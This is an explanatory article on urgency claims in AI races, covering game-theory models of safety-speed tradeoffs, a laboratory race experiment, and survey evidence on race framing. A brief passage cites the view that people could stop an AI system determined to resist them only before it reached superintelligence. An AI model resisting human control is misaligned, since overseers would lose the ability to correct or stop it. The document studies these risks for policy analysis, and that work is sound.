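# Urgency claims in AI races and their effect on speed, testing and accident risk

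## What the urgency claim says and what would make it true

An urgency claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is the argument that a rival will gain a decisive lead unless one acts quickly. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made a typical one in June 2026 when he warned that overregulation could cost the United States its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Companies make the same argument about each other. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two real and barely controlled races, one among a handful of firms and one between two superpowers. People use the claim to justify decisions about speed, such as launching a product, loosening a safety rule, opposing a law or spending public money on data centres. The version about China took hold in Washington after 2017, when the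 Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

### Four premises

What the contestants are supposed to be racing towards is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as competent people. The claim then needs four things to be true:

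1. A rival is close behind.
2. Whoever arrives first gains an advantage that lasts.
3. The chance to arrive first will soon be gone.
4. Moving faster requires giving up some caution.

Speakers often don't mention the caution that developers would give up for speed. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society sums up Washington's reasoning as the belief that the race for AGI is decisive, that the winner gains a permanent advantage, and that maximum acceleration is the only rational strategy. This summary includes nothing about the loss of caution. Graylin goes on to question much of the reasoning in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Sacks's warning partly hides the tradeoff, because calling rules "overregulation" assumes that they slow developers down and add little safety.

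Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, made the urgency claim in writing in his January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, where he told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and asked for the newest commercial models to reach his forces within 30 days of public release. In a speech that month, he said the department now treated such barriers as operational risks (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

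Each premise can fail while the others hold. One premise is that the rival is close. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index that show China catching up fast. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The MMLU figure probably understates the American lead, since models near the top of a test have little room left to differ in score. National rankings are a worse measure of closeness. In 2023 Chatham House pointed out that one index of countries' readiness for AI gives the existence of a national AI strategy the same weight as the rate of internet use. A rival may also be close in skill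 but have a different goal, which is roughly what several specialists think about China's plans.

The same figures are evidence against the idea that first place lasts. If a follower can close most of a gap in thirteen months, the leader is racing for a short-lived advantage. Abiri attributes this to AI spreading through many channels at once. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years, developers openly released about two thirds of the large general-purpose models that appeared in 2023, researchers change employers and countries, and Chinese firms worked around American limits on chip exports. People who expect leads to last point to the cost of data centres, those same export limits, and the difficulty of switching suppliers. They still have to explain why rivals who catch up quickly now will stop doing so later.

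Whether the chance will soon be gone depends on when AGI arrives and whether a latecomer can overtake the leader. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose estimates gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. If that date were right, a developer would lose almost nothing by delaying three months for testing. But estimates have shortened considerably since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade, so the premise that the chance will soon be gone looks stronger than it did in 2023.

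Some ways of going faster don't require less caution. Hegseth's memorandum also orders more computing power, quicker hiring and shared data catalogues, none of which requires shorter tests. Abiri goes further and argues that well-designed rules often speed firms up by reducing uncertainty. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on that question concerns environmental regulation. A car maker facing emission limits is not obviously comparable to a developer waiting for the results of a test for dangerous abilities.

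Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the gain from arriving first exceeds the harm from hurrying. Abiri calls this the assumption of a net security benefit. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the argument defeats itself here, because the assumption that makes the race worth winning also makes it very dangerous. If superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give one state a decisive military advantage, that state's rivals have a strong reason to attack before it gets there, and a state in a hurry is more likely to lose control of what it builds.

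### Decisive advantage, or something like electricity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, lists the possibility of such an advantage first among the hidden premises of the case for racing. Transformer reports that the idea became popular in Washington policy circles under President Biden, along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly.

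Defenders of the urgency claim argue that rivals could stop catching up once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. Each generation would then help to build the next, and the leader may speed up faster than the follower can. A lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. The leader would still have to turn that ability into power. Rendall and colleagues report suggestions that a superintelligent system could neutralise a nuclear deterrent by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that lets no missile through.

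The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks states could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to pass the secrets to rivals before long. A commentator for the Lowy Institute notes that the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and thinks Chinese laboratories are well placed to follow closely. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents differing views on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or mainly put destructive power into more hands. Past leads in AI cannot settle the question, because people did most of the research that produced them.

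The rival view is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that how widely and how well an economy uses it matters much more than building the best model first. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Sacks himself partly shares this view, since he has defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack".

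The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes Hegseth's strategy as a race decided by diffusion, the spread of AI through the armed forces. An army in that kind of race has little reason to rush the training of a new model, but it still has a strong reason to approve existing ones faster.

The two views differ greatly on how much a few months matter. Suppose a decisive advantage requires a lead of at least T months when AI begins to conduct AI research on its own. A six-month lead is then worth almost everything if T is three and very little if T is twenty-four, and one more month matters only when the lead is close to T. Nobody knows what T is, or whether such a threshold exists. That uncertainty gives a cautious official reason to fear any gap, and Quaggin (2026) reported in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling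 ahead in AI race* that some American politicians fear China pulling ahead even slightly.

If AI is more like electricity, the value of a lead grows roughly in proportion to its length. A six-month lead brings at most about six months of earlier benefits, and less if firms need years to reorganise their work around the technology. A month of extra testing then delays the benefits by about a month, which is a real but ordinary loss.

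Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down for safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would want to use the time for safety. Using Aschenbrenner's argument to oppose testing today raises a further problem, because a lead makes nobody safer until its holder slows down and uses it.

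### A race, the belief in one, and talk of one

A race is a contest in which finishing first brings a greater benefit than finishing second, whether or not anyone calls it a race. People may believe they are in one and be wrong. A race narrative is a public account that describes AI development as a race, and a person can spread it without believing it. According to Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

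Whether there is a race depends on which actors are meant. Rendall and colleagues think it far from clear that China and the United States are racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and the US government has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be surprising if it were intent on winning a race. Companies could still be racing each other for customers even if the two states are not racing toward a goal as definite as superintelligence.

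One side's beliefs can decide what the other side does. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather that both held back, and races only if it expects the other to race. Talk that changes this expectation can therefore change the outcome, even if nothing else has changed.

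In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) drew an early distinction between talk of a race and an actual race, and assessed the risks of both. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its ambitions. But they worried that the talk itself could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely, so they looked for other ways to describe the work that would favour cooperation.

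Urgency claims can lead to cut corners because a developer who keeps hearing that second place means ruin will put a lower value on a month of testing, whatever the true stakes. (In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the race itself creates a similar pressure without any urgency claims.) Chatham House made the same point about governments, which might sidestep ethical principles if they judged an advantage urgent enough. *Against the new space race* similarly criticises comparisons with the space race because they present AI as a contest that one country wins at the others' expense and press governments to regulate less.

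Cooperation suffers because each power fears that a binding limit will hold it back more than its rival. Abiri points to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and reads it as containing only one binding commitment, to meet again. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.

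Talk of a race may also be self-fulfilling. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly for this reason. Rendall and colleagues write that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) also attributes the framing's power more to this effect than to its accuracy.

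All of this is plausible, but most of it is argument rather than evidence. One remark at a meeting in Shanghai does not show that any Chinese safety rule failed because of an American statement. The effect of race talk is hard to isolate because people also talk more about a race when competition intensifies. An experiment could isolate it by keeping a game's prizes and rules fixed while describing the game to one group as a race against an enemy and to another in neutral terms. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers evidence about competition itself, since its participants chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind.

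Outside the laboratory, the most useful cases are those in which the rival turned out not to be racing, because a real race cannot then explain the hurry. Timing is also evidence. A company that shortens its tests the week after a competitor's launch is probably reacting to competition. If it shortens them after a speech about the race, when no competitor has done anything new, the speech is the more likely cause. Internal records can show which reasons people gave each other in private, and whether they believed what they were telling the public.

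### The same argument for slowing down

People who want to slow AI down also say that time is running out. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on companies to slow progress for the sake of safety, and Altman and Elon Musk voiced similar views. The usual argument is that dangerous AI is close, losing control of it would be permanent, the time to prevent that is short, and prevention requires giving up some speed. Rendall and colleagues make a version of the claim about limited time, arguing that people could stop a system determined to resist them only before it reached superintelligence.

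Any one of these premises could also be false. AGI may be further off than it seems, a loss of control may be reversible, or safety research may keep up without a slowdown. Sacks and Amodei both argue from urgency, so it would be unfair to reject Sacks's argument for that reason and then accept Amodei's. Both also warn of a loss that would be hard or impossible to undo, so playing it safe is not a reason to prefer either argument.

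A warning about AI's dangers can itself feed a race. *Nature*'s editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* complains that the spectre of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations that want to benefit from it and control it. Some Chinese experts saw Amodei's appeal as part of such a race. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, cites experts who saw the same aim in American calls to slow down and to press on, which was to contain China and keep the United States in front.

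## How a race lowers safety in theory

Economists and philosophers have used game theory to work out when competitors would give up safety for speed. Their models turn the premises of an urgency claim into variables, such as how close the rival is, how bad its victory would be, and how much a competitor gains by finishing early. The models cannot show what AI companies actually do.

### Racing to the precipice

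Later papers on AI races still start from the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the game has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability, a number that chance sets somewhere between zero and a maximum.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
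3. Safety costs speed, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.6 therefore causes a disaster 40% of the time.

In the model, a team values its own working AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which is how much it minds a rival's safe victory. At enmity 0 the team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. Coming first may not be worth much more than coming second, or a disaster may threaten an economy that all the firms care about.

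Suppose now that everyone knows everyone's capability, and call the gap between the top two teams the lead. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth *s* × (1 − enmity) to the follower. It can also try to overtake. Because it starts behind, it must then accept a safety level just below *s* − lead, and that is also roughly what winning is worth to it. Overtaking pays when *s* − lead is greater than *s* × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to *s* being greater than lead ÷ enmity. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower, so:

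**leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and (lead ÷ enmity)**

Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6. The follower would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to overtake. Winning that way is worth 0.3 to the follower, the same as letting the leader win, so it has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the follower could win with a safety just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.35 it gets by letting the leader win.

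| Situation | Lead the teams act on | Enmity | Leader's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the true lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Both wrongly think the lead is smaller | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Both know the true lead, but enmity is higher | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

The row with the false belief is a simple extension of the model. Armstrong and colleagues consider teams that know capabilities correctly and teams that do not know them, and they mention fuzzy information only as a possible refinement. The leader in that row wins, but it gives up two thirds of its safety to hold off a rival that was never close enough to overtake it.

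An urgency claim can raise the risk by persuading a developer that its rival is just behind, which reduces the lead it thinks it has, or that the rival's victory would be intolerable, which raises its enmity. The claim may also be true, and if the lead really is 0.1, the risk is 80% even though nobody has made a mistake.

Exaggerating a rival can hurt the leader more than underrating it. Suppose the leader wrongly believes its lead is 0.5 and chooses total safety, while the follower knows the gap is only 0.3. The follower then wins with a safety level just under 0.7. That fairly safe victory is worth 0.35 to the leader, compared with 0.2 for winning in a panic after exaggerating the rival. At enmity 1, underrating the rival hurts the leader more, because a rival's victory is then worth nothing to it.

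People who want their own side to be further ahead can use the same formula to support their case. At an enmity of 0.5, each extra 0.1 of lead adds 0.2 of safety, and a lead of 0.5 makes the winner completely safe. That is a fair argument for policies such as restricting a rival's access to chips. But a policy that lengthens the lead may also make the two sides more hostile. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Like Aschenbrenner's plan, the argument also depends on the leader using its lead for safety.

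### When knowing more makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of 0% when teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when each team knows everyone's.

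Total ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than having some information, because a team that knows nothing cannot tell a close race from an easy one and so cannot cut safety specifically in close races. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, but it seldom wins unless all its rivals are weak too. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks whenever the follower is close. Public knowledge is still sometimes safer than private knowledge. With enmity and maximum capability both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

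These comparisons contrast ignorance with true information, so they are not an argument against correcting a false rumour. In the worked example, a spy who told both teams that the lead was 0.3, not 0.1, would halve the risk.

### Rivals who can respond

Teams in this model choose once and cannot react to each other, but real developers watch their rivals for years. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) therefore let two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

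What the firms do depends on the size of that risk. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither firm would want to change alone:

- When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- When the risk is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless is not.

The moderate range runs from (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α, where α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers that profit, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, the range runs from 0.5 to 1.

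Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, and one that races earns 0.3448. This difference of only about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. Yet by the same formulas, two firms that start level at the safety threshold would each earn 0.4 by pacing together and about 0.345 by racing. This resembles the trust dilemma between states that Katzke and Futerman describe.

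Urgency claims can do the most harm when the risk is moderate. A firm convinced that its rival will never slow down then does best to race, even if the rival would gladly have slowed down too. When the risk is low, firms race without being persuaded. When it is high, a leader at the safety threshold gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so "they won't stop" is no longer a sufficient reason to race at full speed.

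Secrecy makes restraint harder. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival can see a firm's progress. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can then race unseen during the delay and keep the lead it gains. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, a six-month delay gives the firm a lead worth three months of full-speed development. At moderate risk, pacing can therefore survive only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten it by letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, track their internal models.

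Faster monitoring does not always help, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops developing can never start again, and its rival finds out only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both firms may race until a disaster occurs, because neither expects its rival to respond in time if it stops. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is irrational and will never stop. When trust is moderate, a somewhat shorter delay can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, because each now loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. A much shorter delay makes stopping worthwhile again. In their numerical example, the equilibrium in which both stop fails once the average delay drops below about 2.3 units of time, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only once the delay is below about 0.6.

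Armstrong's teams learn how capable a rival is, and they can use this only to judge how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also see what a rival is doing, so they can reward restraint and respond to a breach. *Racing to Ruin* notes that questions about such responses do not arise in the Armstrong model because its teams choose only once. In related work, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study a race over time in which waiting allows further learning, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

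In practice, an inspector who confirms that a rival has slowed down will probably also learn how far ahead or behind it is. It would be safest to tell the firms whether their rivals are complying but keep the ranking private, if they would accept that. A public league table of models does roughly the opposite, since it shows which firms are close but not whether any of them has slowed down.

### More firms and a bigger prize

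Adding competitors can also lower safety. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

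Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, they can use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power could then reduce safety, although the same limit might improve it when there are many firms.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure what makes firms hurry. The paper models three labs as AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable, and it has three reasons to spend a lot. It values later profits less than earlier ones. It counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, because the other labs share the hazard. Arriving early also improves its odds of commercial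 leadership.

Gan asks how large a cut in hazard a lab would require before accepting one more month of delay. The answer is about 8.3% a month, of which impatience accounts for 0.25%, the shared hazard for 0.5% and the contest for 7.5%. A rule binding all three labs would lower the required cut to 0.25%, because they would share the whole hazard and none could gain on the others.

The contest's share is large partly because of how Gan calculated it. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model reproduced that half. The 7.5% is therefore whatever impatience and shared hazard could not explain. The assumed danger also affects the result. The main version uses a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan repeats the calculation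 at 25%.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the reduction from ending the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share from ending it after the shared-hazard problem | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two problems' effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private benefit of speed, including the benefit of winning, three times as much weight relative to the hazard. At the lower risk, the shared hazard explains more of the difference than the contest does, so the 91% is not a general answer.

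The common rule would also nearly halt capability research. Labs would put 0.06% of their compute into it, and the period would last 69 months instead of 18. If the rule could extend the period by at most 12 months, the risk would fall only from 75% to 47%.

A lab that adopts the strict rule alone achieves much less. Its two rivals cut research from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the overall risk falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments and expect competitors to slow down in response. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small step depends on how big the prize is compared with what each lab would keep anyway, and some would speed up.

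The risk depends heavily on how much labs believe arriving early matters. In Gan's baseline, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If arriving early counted half as much, the factor would be about 1.6 and the risk 49%. If it counted twice as much, the factor would be about 6 and the risk 81%. Persuading every lab that first place is decisive would speed them up in the same way, whether or not it was true.

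If labs immediately published everything they learned about building more capable models, there would be no race, because none could get ahead. Each lab would also bear the full hazard its own research added, and they would all slow to the pace the common rule would set. Gan calls this an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals could read what they publish.

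### Testing the assumptions

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, there is only one winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. That fits a race to a decisive strategic advantage better than a market in which several companies sell similar AI models. When Gan cuts the prize from 50% to 25% of the industry's value and leaves the incentive for an early arrival unchanged, the risk falls from 75% to 49%. However, several developers can also cause several accidents, so the lack of a single winner does not by itself make a shared market safe.

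*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But being first can also be a disadvantage, and firms may wait to learn from a rival's experience. A company that watches a competitor's product fail learns some of what it would otherwise have needed its own safety tests to find out.

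The Armstrong model also simplifies by assuming that each added unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise assumes that safety reduces capability, and it lets governments choose only between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Some precautions set a developer back much less than these models suggest. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer and easier to sell, and finding a fault before release may be quicker than repairing it afterwards. The assumption fits much better when a long test for dangerous abilities delays a finished product.

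Even a precaution that takes few resources may reduce risk less than expected if competitors respond by going faster. In Gan's model, the share of compute that every lab must devote to safety rises from 5% to 25%. Racing labs then increase the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking all the compute they had used to serve customers, and the risk falls only to 54%. The model's labs earn nothing from customers while they race, which makes it look easier to stop serving them than it would be for a real company.

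None of the basic games includes a regulator. A government that can inspect every lab on its territory could impose the common rule that the labs cannot keep voluntarily, and a lab might welcome regulation for that reason. No such authority exists over both the United States and China, so the models describe rivalry between states better than rivalry between firms in one country. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on whether the voluntary safety measures of several leading developers work in the long run.

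Finally, a team that causes a disaster in the Armstrong model loses its prize but faces no further penalty, so it loses no more than its victims do. Real companies can also face lawsuits, recalls and the loss of customers. In the example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, adding a penalty of 0.2 for the responsible team (a fifth of the value of winning) raises the leader's safety from 0.6 to 0.8 and cuts the risk from 40% to 20%. The follower now has more to lose by overtaking recklessly, so the leader can be more cautious.

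A legal penalty works only if the accident can be traced to a company that survives to pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A penalty also would not deter a disaster that left no court to impose it. The models' prediction that racing lowers safety is therefore strongest for the extreme accidents they were built to study, and weaker for a faulty product whose maker will be sued.

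## Laboratory races: what people do when they fall behind

Game theory predicts that competitors give up safety when a rival is close, but it assumes that they work out their best move and play it. Experimenters can test the prediction by paying people to race each other. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran such a race online in 2024 and 2025 and describe it in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

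Earlier experiments had given some reason to expect recklessness. The paper reviews research on contests, in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. The effect varied with gender, current rank and whether someone had won or lost before. Very few of these studies involved a race over several rounds in which risky choices brought both faster progress and growing danger. The closest one it cites is Daniel Zizzo's experiment on a repeated patent race under uncertainty, published in 2002.

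### The rules and the main results

Fernández Domingos and Han analysed data from 338 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Players competed in pairs, each representing a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose simultaneously between a Safe move, which took their company one step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. An Unsafe move also immediately paid 1.4 units more than a Safe one, whatever the rival did.

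Players who won or tied after playing Unsafe risked a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, under the 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

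| Maximum risk | Expected earnings if both always play Safe | Expected earnings if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe moves the players made (from round two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90%, two players who ignored the danger could expect to earn about a ninth of what two careful players would, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Unsafe was tempting because a small lead was enough to win. Only Unsafe moves could put one company ahead of the other, so whoever made more of them won. Against a rival who always played Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds won the whole prize at a 10% risk, even under the highest maximum.

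The data supported neither of the main predictions that the two researchers had registered before collecting any data. They had expected players to be more careful under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one. They had also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved, and its members played Unsafe significantly more often than the others. That suggests people respond to a drop in danger if it is large enough, but the groups also differed in other ways. The 10% group played later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In analyses that adjust for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in play is no longer statistically significant.

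### Copying a rival or catching up

The findings about rivals come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data. This is a good way to find explanations worth testing, but it is more likely than a planned test to produce a chance result.

The clearest pattern is that players imitate their rivals. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds that a player plays Unsafe are about 1.83 times as high if the rival played Unsafe in the previous round (a coefficient of 0.607). For a player who had just played Safe and would otherwise have had an even chance of playing Unsafe, this raises the chance to about 65%.

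The evidence for imitation is weaker in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the coefficient falls to 0.282, an odds ratio of 1.33, with a p-value of 0.057. The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and by convention it should be below 0.05. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs. The researchers warn against interpreting any of these figures as the effect of one move on the next, because each move depends on everything that came before it.

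The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, although it gave the paper its title. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter (p = 0.048). That analysis controls for what the player did in the first round. Without that control, the effect is not significant (p = 0.113).

The effect also changes with the players' last moves:

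| Last round | Odds of an Unsafe move for each further step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | × 0.74 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | × 0.92 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | × 1.19 |
| Both played Unsafe | × 1.23 |

Only the figure for two Safe moves has its own p-value; the others are sums of the paper's coefficients. Those sums suggest that people who had just played Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do it again when they were further ahead. These cases matter because about 58% of all moves were Unsafe, so both players can have chosen Safe in at most about 42% of rounds. In simpler versions of the analysis, which ignore these combinations, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but not significantly.

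The confusion likely arises because a player's position was determined by their past moves. Reckless players got ahead by being reckless and probably stayed that way, which would make leaders look careless even if falling behind made everyone more reckless. The raw averages show more Unsafe play among people who were behind, and the true effect could be larger than the regressions suggest. A better test would give one player a head start at random, so that position no longer depended on how reckless a player already was.

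If imitation is the stronger influence, a developer may react more to what a rival has done than to how far ahead the rival is. A report that a competitor had skipped a safety test would then be more dangerous than a report that it was two months ahead. The experiment cannot confirm this, but the idea fits the distinction in Fudenberg and Koh's models between learning a rival's position and learning whether it is holding back.

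To explain the copying, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe make the same move every round. Conditionally Safe starts with a Safe move and Conditionally Antisocial Safe with an Unsafe one, and both then copy the rival's last move. Members of a simulated population tend to switch to strategies that earn more. When this tendency is strong, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at the 10% maximum, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Always Safe does badly at all three levels because a rival can beat it with one Unsafe move.

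The model matches the real players best when its simulated players only weakly favour copying those who earn more, and one change in twenty is random. Part of the fit therefore comes from noise. The model shows that copying could keep unsafe behaviour going, but not that it did so among the real players.

Conditionally Safe succeeds at the 90% maximum because it loses to a rival who always plays Unsafe. It stays half a step behind until the end, so it never risks a setback. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. This leaves out harm to other people, the main reason to worry about accidents in an AI race. Losing would not protect an AI developer if the winner's system caused a disaster for everyone, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

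The players were not developers. Their average age was 28.5, 44% were South African, and they could earn a bonus of at most £5. Everyone faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how much more careful people would have been without one. It also did not test an urgency claim, because nobody was told a false story about a competitor. Each player could see the other's last move, progress and accumulated risk on the screen, so there was little about a rival's position that anyone could have exaggerated.

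### Telling people about a race

Survey researchers have come closer to testing urgency claims themselves, although mostly on the public. For *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gave Americans different arguments about an arms race with China. Some read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a senior national security official. Others read that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. The researchers then asked everyone whether the country should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant losing some of its advantages.

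The argument for staying ahead barely changed people's answers. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, which is some evidence against the complaint in *Nature* that frightening talk about AI fuels competition. But Hawking's warning about the same war had no clear effect, so the result may be partly due to who gave the warning or to chance.

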